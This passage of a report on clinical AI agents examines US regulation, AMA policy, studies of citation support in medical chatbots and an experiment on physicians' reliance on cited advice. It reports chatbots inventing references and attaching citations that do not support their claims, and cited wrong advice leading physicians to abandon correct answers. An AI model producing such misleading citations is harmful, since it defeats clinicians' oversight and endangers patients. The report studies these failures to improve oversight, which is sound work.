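An agent of this kind would fail Criterion 3 as well as Criterion 4, because it replaces the professional's judgement instead of informing it. Criterion 3 also requires the recommendation to go to a health professional. The FDA says software that supports or makes recommendations to patients is a device, so a chatbot can't rely on this exemption for advice it gives directly to patients.

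Adding an approval step is of limited help, because an agent makes many choices before it reaches a recommendation. Suppose Dr Shah had to approve the lisinopril renewal and saw this basis: potassium 4.4 on 12 March, limit 5.5, result less than 12 months old. Every item is true and is what the agent relied on, and she has time to read it and fully understands it. She could still approve the renewal, because nothing on the screen points to the June result that the agent missed. To catch the error, she would have to search the chart herself, which is the work she had handed to the agent.

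A better screen would show how the agent searched, for example "serum potassium only; whole-blood results not searched". But an agent may make dozens of such choices in one run, and listing them all would cause the information overload that the FDA warns against. Somebody has to decide in advance which choices could hurt a patient, and test whether clinicians notice when one of them is wrong.

Falling outside the exemption does not determine what an agent must record either. The maker of a regulated device must investigate complaints and report serious harm, among other duties, but no general US rule requires a trace of each run. Hospitals that want traces have to ask for them in the contract, as they do in Europe.

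### Source attributes: information about the tool

For a short time, federal rules also required developers of certified EHR software to give users a set of facts, called source attributes, about the predictive tools they included. This requirement came from ONC's HTI-1 rule and applied to what the rule called predictive decision support interventions. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the definition, which covers technology that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Many clinical AI agents would fit this definition. A hospital that bought an agent separately from its EHR could not count on receiving the source attributes.

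HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from a health IT association, lists what the attributes had to cover, including the developer and funding source, intended and out-of-scope uses, the training and test data, and whether the tool used demographic or social data. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language description from the EHR, either on screen or through a link. ONC called these the AI "model card" requirements, and the deadline for meeting them was 31 December 2024.

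Source attributes describe where a tool came from but don't provide provenance for a particular recommendation. In the potassium case, the doctor might have learned from them that the developers had tested the model on few patients with kidney disease, which would have been a good reason for extra care. She could not have learned from them that the agent had used Monday's creatinine.

In December 2025 ONC proposed to "fully remove" the model card requirements, according to its fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, another legal commentary, attributes the proposal to the cards' lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. HealthDay (2026) reported in May that, according to the regulators, few clinicians had used the cards. The administration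 also expected more competition and innovation. Abridge, which makes software that drafts visit notes, broadly supported the proposal as a "necessary modernization". A consultant to digital health companies argued that the old rules overburdened EHR systems.

On the other side, the American Hospital Association argued that hospitals had long struggled with AI tools whose workings they could not see, and that the information was critical to trust and patient safety. The American College of Physicians warned that a lack of clarity could increase liability costs and undermine clinicians' trust. Leigh Burchell, of the EHR maker Altera Digital Health, said the developers in her trade group had differing views on the cards, although the group thought companies should be open about the data behind AI recommendations.

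The low use of the cards is a weaker argument against them than it looks. A doctor seeing a patient has little reason to read about training data, but a hospital committee deciding whether to buy the tool may read the card once and make a decision that affects thousands of patients. Counting doctors' clicks would miss almost all of that use. At least some of the evidence also came from developers, who paid to produce the cards.

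It does, however, count against the reasoning behind the FDA's exemption. The FDA recommends that makers satisfy Criterion 4 by describing the intended use, the patient population, the data and the testing, and the model cards contained much of this information. If most clinicians did not open the cards, it is hard to assume they will study the same information when a vendor supplies it under the FDA's guidance. They may still check the individual patient's values, which the cards did not contain.

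ONC published the final HTI-5 rule on 28 October 2026. The rule removed 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34, revised seven and left 39 unchanged, but it dropped the model card requirements as proposed. From 28 December 2026, certified software no longer has to support source attributes, and developers no longer have to meet the related risk-management requirements for predictive tools. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports an expected saving of $1.5 billion from the whole rule. The EHR Association (2026), the trade group that Burchell chairs, welcomed several of the changes while it was still studying the text.

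Developers may keep publishing the cards, and a hospital can require them by contract, though a large hospital system can probably negotiate this more easily than a small rural one. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians objected to having to vet AI, and that ONC may return to AI oversight in a later rule, possibly HTI-6. It is unclear whether such a rule would bring back any disclosure.

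Certified software must still let users give feedback on evidence-based interventions, such as an alert that follows a published guideline. This requirement may be more useful for oversight than the cards were, because a hospital could use the feedback to find alerts that clinicians consistently reject. It does not cover predictive tools, whose faulty recommendations are often harder to spot from a single case.

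### What the American Medical Association recommends

At its annual meeting in June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American physicians, adopted a policy on AI for clinical decision support that takes up some of the questions these rules leave open. According to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth in policies to ensure physician oversight*, the AMA will work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for evaluation, validation, transparency, explainability and evidence attribution (showing what evidence a recommendation comes from).

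The policy also calls for regular audits of AI clinical tools, including a comprehensive review each year. A significant change to a model, its training data or a clinical guideline could trigger an audit. Auditing after a guideline changes is valuable because an unchanged agent can become wrong when medical knowledge changes. But a hospital can only carry out such an audit if its logs show which model version and guideline edition the agent used. The policy commits the AMA to work for these standards but does not bind vendors, hospitals or doctors.

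On 13 October 2026 the AMA followed this with a framework, also non-binding, for agentic AI that performs clinical functions. Its central principle, as quoted in Kallur's summary for the National Law Review, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The framework sets out four topics, each with questions for healthcare providers. They might apply to the lisinopril agent as follows.

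| Topic | Question in the framework | A possible answer for the lisinopril agent |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What clinical function does the AI perform? | It renews listed blood-pressure drugs for adults who already take them |
| Evidence and risk | What shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails? | Tests of how often it finds the latest potassium result, since a missed one could be fatal |
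| Authority and oversight | What may it do, and under what conditions? | It may send a renewal only after a search that covers every potassium code |
| Accountability | Who is responsible for the risks and outcomes? | The vendor for the search, the clinic for the protocol and for checking the results |

The AMA expects providers to revisit the evidence and the agent's authority as they monitor it. This suits agents better than the FDA's exemption because it doesn't depend on a clinician reviewing each decision. The AMA asks for evidence that the agent performs well, and it lets providers reduce the agent's permissions if that evidence gets worse. Utah's phases work in a similar way, though the state's agreement rates show how easily a programme can collect the wrong evidence. Kallur's summary doesn't give a minimum set of log fields or an error rate at which an agent should lose authority,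 so each provider would have to set its own.

The framework assigns accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By that measure, a doctor who approved the lisinopril renewal from a screen that left out the June result would bear less responsibility than her signature suggests. Someone could establish this afterwards only with a record of what the screen had shown her, and neither HIPAA nor the EHR certification criteria require anyone to keep one.

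## Citation tests: whether the source supports the statement

The FDA wants clinicians to be able to open the sources behind a recommendation, and software usually provides them as citations. Suppose the potassium agent writes "Give potassium tablets at the standard dose" and adds a citation. The citation can be faulty in four ways.

| Fault | Example | Can a machine check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | The agent cites a 2021 trial of potassium tablets that nobody ran | Yes, by searching PubMed, the main index of medical papers, or a similar database |
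| Its details are wrong | The agent cites the hospital's real protocol but gives the wrong year | Mostly, by comparing the details with a catalogue entry |
| It does not support the statement | The cited page is about potassium given by drip, not tablets | Partly, because a language model can compare the two texts but makes some mistakes |
| It supports the statement but is outdated or wrong for this patient | The protocol recommends that dose, but only for people with healthy kidneys | A machine can flag a replaced edition if someone keeps a list. Whether the advice suits the patient depends on her chart and on clinical judgement |

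*When fluency outpaces provenance* similarly distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. It argues that citations, as usually displayed, often show only whether the source exists, and not always reliably.

The potassium draft had the last of these faults. The newer creatinine result appeared in neither the draft nor the protocol, so a test that compares the two would have passed the citation.

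### Invented references and wrong details

Language models still invent references when they answer without looking up sources. In March 2026, for *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) asked three chatbots, with web search off, each for ten recent papers on each of ten topics in the intensive care of brain injury and stroke. Two specialists looked up all 300 references without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

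In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested three other chatbots with search left on. In July they asked the chatbots questions based on 20 new reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, and collected 720 answers.

| Model | Web search | Real paper, wrong details | No such paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Off | 15% | 8% |
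| GPT-5.3 | Off | 42% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | Off | 23% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | On | 5.9% | 23 citations (under 1%) |
| GPT-5.5 | On | 1.5% | None found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On | 0.2% | None found |

The top and bottom halves of the table are not strictly comparable, because the models, questions and counting methods differ. But the gap is large, and search probably explains much of it. A chatbot that has just found a paper can copy its details instead of reconstructing them.

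Software can catch most invented references by looking up the identifier and comparing the title. Checking only that the identifier works isn't enough, because three of the 85 invented references in Seifi and Seyfi's test had one that resolved correctly. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) found a much more common version of this problem when models were told to cite PubMed identifiers in answers about rare neuromuscular diseases. Of the 577 identifiers Claude Opus 4.6 produced, about 94% belonged to real papers, but only 15.3% belonged to papers on neuromuscular disease, so most led to real papers on other subjects.

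### SourceCheckup and MedCite

The best-known early test of citation support in medicine is SourceCheckup, which pairs each statement in an answer with the sources cited for it and has a language model judge whether they support it. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, used it to test seven models on 800 common medical questions, checking 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the sources failed to fully support between 50% and 90% of the answers. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half the answers were not fully supported. Doctors' independent assessments backed up the automated results.

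If unsupported statements were spread randomly across answers, an answer with five statements would have an 83% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.7⁵). The observed share of such answers was much lower, so unless the answers were very short, the unsupported statements were probably concentrated in some of them. Finding one is a reason to be more suspicious of the rest of that answer. GPT-4o is an old model, so these figures are better read as a baseline than as a description of current systems.

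*MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures of citation support. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support at least part of their statement. For example, an answer might state that potassium tablets can irritate the stomach and should be taken with food, and cite three papers. One supports the point about irritation, another supports the point about food, and the third is about blood pressure. Recall for this statement is 100% because the papers support both points, but precision is 67% because one of the three papers supports neither.

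In one of the MedCite experiments, GPT-4o answered biomedical questions without citing anything. Separate software then searched PubMed for each statement and attached the papers it found. Citation recall was 79.7% and precision was 81.0%. The citations often supported the statements, but GPT-4o was not given these papers when it wrote the answers, so they can help a reader check a statement but do not show its provenance.

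Retrieval-augmented generation gives a model documents before it answers, but this does not fully solve the problem of citations that don't support the statements they are attached to. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside one such model. They found that citing a passage and drawing the statement from it are separable processes, so the model can do one without the other.

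GPT-4o could also produce well-formatted citations from memory, but they were all to papers from before 2018. Software can easily flag old papers, but it is harder to tell whether they are outdated, because a trial from 2010 may still be the best evidence on its question.

### A test in stages, from claim to quote

A doctor who is given only a link to a long guideline has to search it for the relevant sentence. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can show the doctor that sentence, so that she can check an answer without opening another document.

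GPT-4o-mini wrote 222 questions from 74 sections of four American guidelines, which covered high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. A third of the questions asked for a fact, a third described a patient, and a third asked how to discuss the options with a patient. A search step ran once, and all fourteen models received the sections it selected, so differences between the models came from how they wrote and quoted. Each model had to answer in two or three short sentences and attach a short, word-for-word quote to every claim.

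The evaluation then had four stages:

1. *Claim.* Software splits the answer into sentences, and a language model keeps those that make a checkable clinical claim.
2. *Citation.* Software checks that a citation covers the claim. In the main analysis, a citation counts only for the nearest claim before it.
3. *Verbatim quote.* Ordinary code searches for the quote in the cited section. It tolerates differences in formatting and an ellipsis in the middle.
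4. *Full support.* Another language model, called the judge, sees the question, the claim and its quotes but not the rest of the guideline. It decides whether the quotes support all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or contradict it.

The certified claim rate is the share of claims that pass every stage:

certified claim rate = claims fully supported by their verbatim quotes ÷ all claims.

Here is how that works for ten invented claims about potassium tablets.

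| Stage | Claims left | Why claims dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 10 | |
| Has a citation | 9 | One claim, about when to stop the tablets, has no citation |
| Has a verbatim quote | 8 | One quote has "must" where the protocol has "should" |
| Quote supports at least part of the claim | 7 | One claim is about tablets, but its quote is about a drip |
| Quote supports the whole claim | 4 | Three claims resemble "Take the tablets with food and repeat the blood test tomorrow", with a quote that mentions only the food |

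The certified claim rate is 4 out of 10, or 40%. A vendor with these results could truthfully advertise that 80% of its claims have a verbatim quote. It could also report 50% full support by counting only those eight claims. The certified claim rate is more useful to a doctor because it also counts the two claims without a quote.

### What the fourteen models achieved

The table gives the results for eight of the fourteen models, as percentages of each model's claims. The last column adds claims for which a later search found the missing evidence in the sections the model had received.

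| Model | With a verbatim quote | Certified claim rate | After the search for missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

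The best models certified 72–78% of their claims, so a doctor would still have to look up roughly one claim in four. The two lowest-scoring models, both small, often left out citations or misquoted the guideline.

Claude Opus 5 copied accurately but quoted too little. Of its 645 claims with a verbatim quote, the judge found full support for 244, partial support for 399 and no support for two. One answer recommended counselling a pregnant woman about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quote covered the aspirin, dose and preeclampsia, but not the 12 weeks. The advice may be right, but a doctor could not confirm the timing from the quote.

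To find out whether such details came from the guidelines, Zhang and colleagues had a language model search the same sections for the missing evidence. It returned a passage for 316 of Claude Opus 5's claims, which raised the share with support from 37.1% to 85.1%. So most of the unsupported details were probably in the text Claude had been given, but Claude hadn't quoted them. The 85.1% is probably somewhat too high, because software confirmed that each new passage appeared word for word in the guideline, but nobody checked again that the passage supplied the missing evidence.

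The instructions also had a large effect. The original prompt asked for a "short" quote. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a quote that supported every point of the claim, the certified claim rate rose to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 88.6% for GPT-5-mini. Some of the apparent difference in quality therefore comes from how models interpret "short". Sentence length matters too, because longer sentences contain more details to support, and Claude Opus 5 wrote many more long sentences than GPT-5.4. But Claude Opus 5 also did worse on claims of under 25 words. Among those with a verbatim quote, 59% were fully supported, compared with 81% for GPT-5.4.

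Small gaps between models' scores mean little. Zhang and colleagues ran the whole evaluation three times. Claude Opus 5 scored 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2%, and the published headline figure was the lowest of the three. The order of the top four models also changed between runs.

### Checking the AI judges

These results depend on a language model's judgement of what counts as support. Two of the researchers labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotes without seeing the model's verdicts, and agreed with it on 91% and 89% of them. The model was stricter in every disagreement, and both researchers accepted all 30 claims it had marked as fully supported, so its errors probably made the tested models look slightly worse than they were. However, 70 pairs is a small sample, and independent checkers would have been better.

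The choice of judge can change the scores considerably. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the judge, 73.5% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's claims were fully supported with a verbatim quote, compared with 53.6% with Grok 4.3. GPT-5-mini came first under all three judges that Zhang and colleagues tried, so the broad ranking is more trustworthy than any single percentage. DeepSeek V4 Flash also selected the guideline sections, filtered the claims and searched for the missing evidence. It was one of the fourteen models tested, but Zhang and colleagues found no sign that it favoured its own answers.

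Physicians and AI judges seem to disagree mainly about small medical inferences. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with two physicians on 300 cited claims and found 91.3% agreement. A typical dispute was over a claim that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needs no dose change. (eGFR estimates kidney function, and lower is worse.) The cited text stated only that the drug was not recommended below 30. Physicians accepted 82% of such inferences, and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%.

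The physicians were using background knowledge, as they would on a ward, but the stricter reading has merit. A drug that is unsuitable below 30 may need a lower dose at 45, and a doctor could not learn that from the quoted sentence. The judge is right to object if a doctor is meant to be able to confirm a dose from the quote alone.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), a study outside medicine, had six language models assess 624 pairs of claims and citations. Their answers always matched on whether a link opened, which takes no judgement, but differed in 263 decisions about whether a source was relevant and 115 about whether it supported the claim. The study also tested eight models as judges of support and found no statistically significant difference between them, so a hospital may not need the most expensive one. But the reference answers came from the panel of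 six models, so the study could not detect mistakes all six shared.

An AI judge also needs access to the source. Ahmed and colleagues report that AI judges accepted invented citations as valid when they had no outside data to check them against. A hospital's software should therefore look up the source, check that the quote appears in it, and only then use a language model to judge whether the source supports the statement. The first two steps take little enough computation to run on every citation before a doctor sees the draft.

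### Tying each statement to a source

Another approach is to build the sources into the system. Ahmed and colleagues built a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) for six rare neuromuscular diseases. Each fact drawn from the literature carries the PubMed identifier of its paper, and GPT-4.1 writes its answers from these facts. All 203 identifiers it cited led to papers in the right field.

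It is less clear whether the cited papers supported the statements. The study's abstract reports 99% "claim-support agreement" on 200 claims, but this means 99% of the claims did not contradict the cited paper's abstract. The cited abstracts directly supported only 53% of the claims. The other abstracts were on the right topic but did not establish the claim, although the full papers may have contained more support. GPT-4.1 both wrote the answers and judged whether the abstracts supported them.

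Ahmed and colleagues also describe the system as 100% verifiable because it stores all the evidence behind each answer. But only 37% of claims had their own citation. To check the others, a reader would have to search a stored list that averaged 199 papers per case. An investigator with a few days might find that list useful, but a doctor with half a minute would not. Three neurologists did rate the system's answers as easier to verify than those of two comparison systems. One of those two produced no verifiable citations, but this was to be expected because it had received much of the same source text without the identifiers.

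Training can also help. *MedAgent-R1* compares a model trained to cite faithfully with one trained only on outcomes. Physicians judged that the cited text failed to support 5.2% of the first model's claims and 29.9% of the second's. The sample deliberately included many suspect claims, so neither figure is the rate to expect in use, but the gap is large.

### Support is not correctness

A statement can be correct even if the cited source doesn't support it. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) had three models assess 97 clinical trials for risk of bias, meaning flaws in how a trial was run that could distort its result. On a simple two-way scale, the models matched human reviewers 90–98% of the time. But GPT-5, one of the three models, checked the models' explanations against the trial reports and found support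 for only 60–65%.

The checking method may explain some of that gap. For each explanation, software picked five short passages from the report, and GPT-5 saw only those. If the evidence was elsewhere in the report, the explanation counted as unsupported. Even so, a hospital that checked only whether the answers were right would not have known that many of the explanations might be unreliable.

A quote can fully support a claim that is wrong because the quoted guideline is out of date. This is more dangerous than a correct claim that its quote doesn't support. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a supported claim can be wrong, and say their test measures verifiability, not clinical correctness.

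Their questions were also easier than real ones in that the guidelines always contained the answer, because GPT-4o-mini wrote each question from a guideline section. Two clinical professionals reviewed 135 questions from an earlier version. One approved all of them, and the other approved 130 and suggested new wording for five. This shows that the questions were reasonable, but not that they resemble what doctors ask on a ward, where the guidelines may not contain an answer and the model may supply one anyway.

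### Should partial support count as failure?

Claude Opus 5 scored 37.1%, the share of claims that a doctor could confirm from the quotes alone. If partial support had counted as success, it would have scored 97.7%, the share of claims with a relevant quote.

The strict rule treats all missing details alike, although some matter far more than others. If a quote leaves out that a tablet is taken by mouth, nobody is at risk. If it leaves out the week to start aspirin, the doctor has to look it up. Zhang and colleagues sorted the shortfalls by type, and most were details that the claim added to the quote. But in 40 of Claude Opus 5's claims, the wording was stronger than the guideline's, as when "should" becomes "must". In nine, the claim covered more patients than the quote did. Both problems are rarer than added details but easier to miss, because the quote looks like a match. For a potassium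 order, a hospital could reasonably ignore most added details but insist on full support for the dose, the timing and the patients it applies to.

### Omissions

All of these tests start from what the model wrote, so they can't detect relevant facts that it left out. The certified claim rate also doesn't penalise a refusal to answer, because a refusal contains no claim.

Liu and colleagues measured omissions by comparing the chatbots' references with the studies that Cochrane's reviewers had included. Answers cited 39.2% of those studies on average. GPT-5.5 cited 63.1%, Claude Sonnet 5 cited 37.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro cited 17.3%. A test that counted only faulty citations would have ranked Gemini first because it made the fewest errors in its references, but it cited only about four studies per answer, while GPT-5.5 cited about sixteen.

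The chatbots also favoured large trials. Each doubling of a trial's size was associated with 50% higher odds that at least one answer would cite it. This may be sensible, since large trials usually provide stronger evidence, but readers would not learn about the smaller trials that the answers left out. A chatbot can answer a question well without citing every study, so the 39.2% figure doesn't measure the quality of the answers.

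In the potassium case, an omission could be worse than a bad citation. Suppose the agent writes "Give the standard dose with food" and quotes the protocol accurately for both points, but leaves out the next line, which halves the dose for patients with kidney disease. The answer's certified claim rate is still 100%. To catch the omission, somebody has to decide beforehand what a potassium order must address, such as kidney function and other drugs that raise potassium, and check each draft against that list.

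## The CORA experiment: how citations change physicians' decisions

A citation test compares one text with another without requiring a medical decision. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied the next step, in which a physician reads the cited source and decides whether to follow the advice. The FDA's exemption for decision-support software depends on physicians doing this well.

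The researchers built CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), which answers dermatology questions using retrieval-augmented generation. For the physicians' questions, it searched 72 European guidelines and a standard textbook. One model checks whether the retrieved passages are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, it rewrites the search and tries again, for up to three rounds. A second model, Llama 4 Scout, answers from the ten most relevant passages and lists the ones it used.

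### What the physicians did

Forty-six physicians from 21 countries took part, all of whom assess skin conditions in their work. Twenty of them had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice exam questions, which gave 736 decisions. Every question had the same steps:

1. The physician read the question and chose an answer alone.
2. She saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, and marked each passage as "Supports" or "Does not support".
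3. She kept her first answer or changed it.

The researchers told physicians to judge support separately from whether they thought CORA was right, and placed a reminder above every passage. They did not tell physicians that some of CORA's answers were wrong. They removed the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that a source's reputation would not influence the ratings. The software that highlighted the relevant sentences was not given CORA's chosen answer.

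These conditions made checking easier than it is on a ward, because physicians could not skip the sources and did not have to search a long guideline for the right sentence.

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 498 | 23 |
| First answer wrong | 110 | 105 |

Accuracy rose from 70.8% (521 of 736) to 82.6% (608 of 736). Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

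CORA was right in about 87% of the decisions, so physicians who accepted all its answers without reading anything would have scored higher than these physicians did. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of oversight. When a model is usually right, physicians can score well by agreeing with it, even if they catch none of its errors.

### Two measures of reliance

Chanda and colleagues therefore also looked at the decisions in which the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right. They used two measures from earlier research on human reliance on AI:

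relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to CORA's right answer ÷ all wrong first answers where CORA was right

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ all right first answers where CORA was wrong

Ideally, both would be 100%. A physician who always deferred to CORA would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse. The table splits the results by whether the physician had judged at least one citation supportive.

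| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

Physicians were much more likely to switch to CORA's answer when they judged that a citation supported it, whether or not CORA was right. With a citation they judged supportive, they switched to CORA's right answer 77% of the time and abandoned their own right answer when CORA was wrong 65% of the time (15 of 23). Without one, these rates were 34% and 8%.

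Scepticism also led physicians to reject correct answers. When they had started with a wrong answer and saw no support for CORA's right one, they turned down the correction in 33 of 50 cases.

Both measures leave out the 44 decisions in which the physician's first answer and CORA's were both wrong (215 wrong first answers, minus the 171 where CORA was right). All 110 corrections came from those 171, so reading the sources never led a physician to the right answer when CORA was also wrong.

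### Where the 23 lost answers came from

Physicians lost 23 right answers in total, but the table accounts for only 17 (15 + 2). The paper doesn't explain the other six. CORA may have agreed with the physician's right answer, and she may have changed it while reading the passages. Or CORA may have been wrong, and she may have switched to a third option, which the analysis did not count. Someone could check this using the study's public data.

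The paper's other percentages imply that four of the six came with a citation judged supportive and two did not. The pattern would hold even if all six belonged in the table, with physicians keeping 8 of 27 right answers where they saw support and 23 of 27 where they did not.

The finding looks less alarming when all the right first answers are counted, including those CORA agreed with. Physicians gave up 19 of 424 (4.5%) when they thought the citations supported CORA's advice and 4 of 97 (4.1%) when they did not. The rates were close because CORA was seldom wrong when its citations looked supportive, so physicians had some reason to trust that impression. The danger lies in the minority of cases where the citations seemed to support wrong advice, because the physician had already done the check that was supposed to protect the patient.

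### How a wrong answer can look supported

Physicians judged at least one of CORA's citations supportive in about half of the decisions where CORA was wrong, compared with about 81% of those where it was right. According to Chanda and colleagues, a typical misleading source is about the right disease or drug but lacks the specific evidence that would make the answer correct.

One of the study's questions asked physicians to distinguish two forms of rosacea, a condition that reddens the face. One form causes redness and often visible blood vessels, and the other adds pimple-like bumps. In a hypothetical case, the patient has redness but no bumps, and CORA chooses the form with bumps, citing a passage that describes persistent redness of the central face as typical of that form. The passage is accurate and fits the patient, but it doesn't support the answer because redness is typical of both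 forms. To notice this, the physician has to check whether the passage rules out the other form, which is harder than checking whether it matches the patient.

An outdated guideline or a mistaken textbook can fully support a wrong answer, so Chanda and colleagues go too far in writing that when CORA was wrong, no cited source could truly have supported its answer. The questions also came from existing exam collections, and if an answer key was wrong or out of date, a physician who followed a good source would have counted as misled. Only 23 decisions fell in the crucial cell, so a few such questions would affect the result.

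### Did the citations cause the deference?

The study can't establish that supportive citations caused physicians to change their decisions, because the researchers did not assign support at random. They recorded how each physician rated the citations, then compared the decisions. A physician who is unsure of her answer may be more inclined both to rate an ambiguous passage as supportive and to change her mind. Her doubt would then explain both the rating and the change. She also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so she may have been persuaded by the answer first and then rated the passages more favorably. Physicians' agreement on individual citations was only low to moderate, so the ratings partly depend on the physician.

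The experiment also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations. Chanda and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in which flawed advice from a language model made physicians less accurate even though the advice came with no sources. Physicians might have lost some of the 15 answers even if CORA had cited nothing.

The overall gain of 11.8 points has the same problem, and some of it may have come from physicians looking at each question a second time. Citations may have made the advice more persuasive, but retrieval did little to make it more accurate. Retrieval raised Llama 4's score on the larger set of exam questions by only 1.4 points, so the model without retrieval would probably have given physicians much the same answers.

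Each group had few cases of wrong advice. The 95% interval for self-reliance runs from 17% to 53% with perceived support and from 79% to 100% without it. The intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But physicians who see support might resist wrong advice as rarely as one time in six or slightly more than half the time, a difference that would matter to a hospital.

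The questions were written exam items with one correct option, and wrong answers harmed nobody. They also came only from the 45.5% of the collection for which CORA judged it had found enough evidence. In ordinary use, CORA would also get questions like the excluded ones, probably with weaker sources.

Llama 4 Scout was not a leading model by the time of the study. The researchers chose it because a hospital can run it on its own computers and keep the version fixed, which suits patient data. A stronger model would make fewer errors, but the remaining ones might well be harder to spot if the model is also better at finding passages that seem to support them.

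### Random citations and lay readers' trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one or five, but the participants were lay people and made no decisions. In March 2024, 303 people each typed ten questions of their own into a website, read ChatGPT's answers and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw links from a web search on the answer, while others saw links taken from earlier participants' questions, so theirs were usually irrelevant.

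Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance. Adding links beyond the first to make an answer look well supported therefore gains little trust, at least with this audience.

The evidence that random citations raised trust is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In the main analysis, citations raised trust by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, but making them random reduced that gain by 0.27, leaving about 0.13. The analysis does not test whether this remaining gain differs from zero. It also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave around ten, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The results suggest that citations raised trust a little and that people gave some weight to whether they were relevant.

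Trust and reliance are also different outcomes. Ding and colleagues did not compare trust in right and wrong answers, so they could not tell whether citations led anyone to accept an error.

*Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) has a similar limitation, although its participants were specialists. In the study, 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that shows references and previews of the source text. They preferred UroBot for trust and ease of verifying sources. But UroBot also gave more correct recommendations (73% against 50%), so its citations may not have been the reason. Higher trust is desirable only if clinicians trust the chatbot less when its advice is wrong.

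### An experiment that would settle it

Chanda and colleagues propose independently varying whether the advice is right and what kind of citation comes with it. Here is how the design might apply to a potassium order for a patient with failing kidneys.

| Citation shown | Right advice: a reduced dose | Wrong advice: the standard dose |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the advice | Current protocol for kidney disease | Withdrawn protocol that gave everyone the standard dose |
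| On topic only | General page on potassium tablets | The same page |
| Contradicts the advice | The withdrawn protocol | The current protocol |
| None | No source | No source |

Researchers would randomly assign each physician's cases to these eight combinations. The most important comparison is between wrong advice with an on-topic citation and wrong advice with no citation. If physicians keep fewer right answers when they see the on-topic citation, the citation itself does harm. Another group should answer each question twice without advice, to measure the effect of a second look.

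*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) offers a precedent for part of this. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to one of three forms of AI advice on written sepsis cases and withheld the advice on one randomly chosen case per physician. This let them compare aided and unaided decisions without always putting the unaided one first. Physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case, so a larger experiment need not take much of each physician's time.

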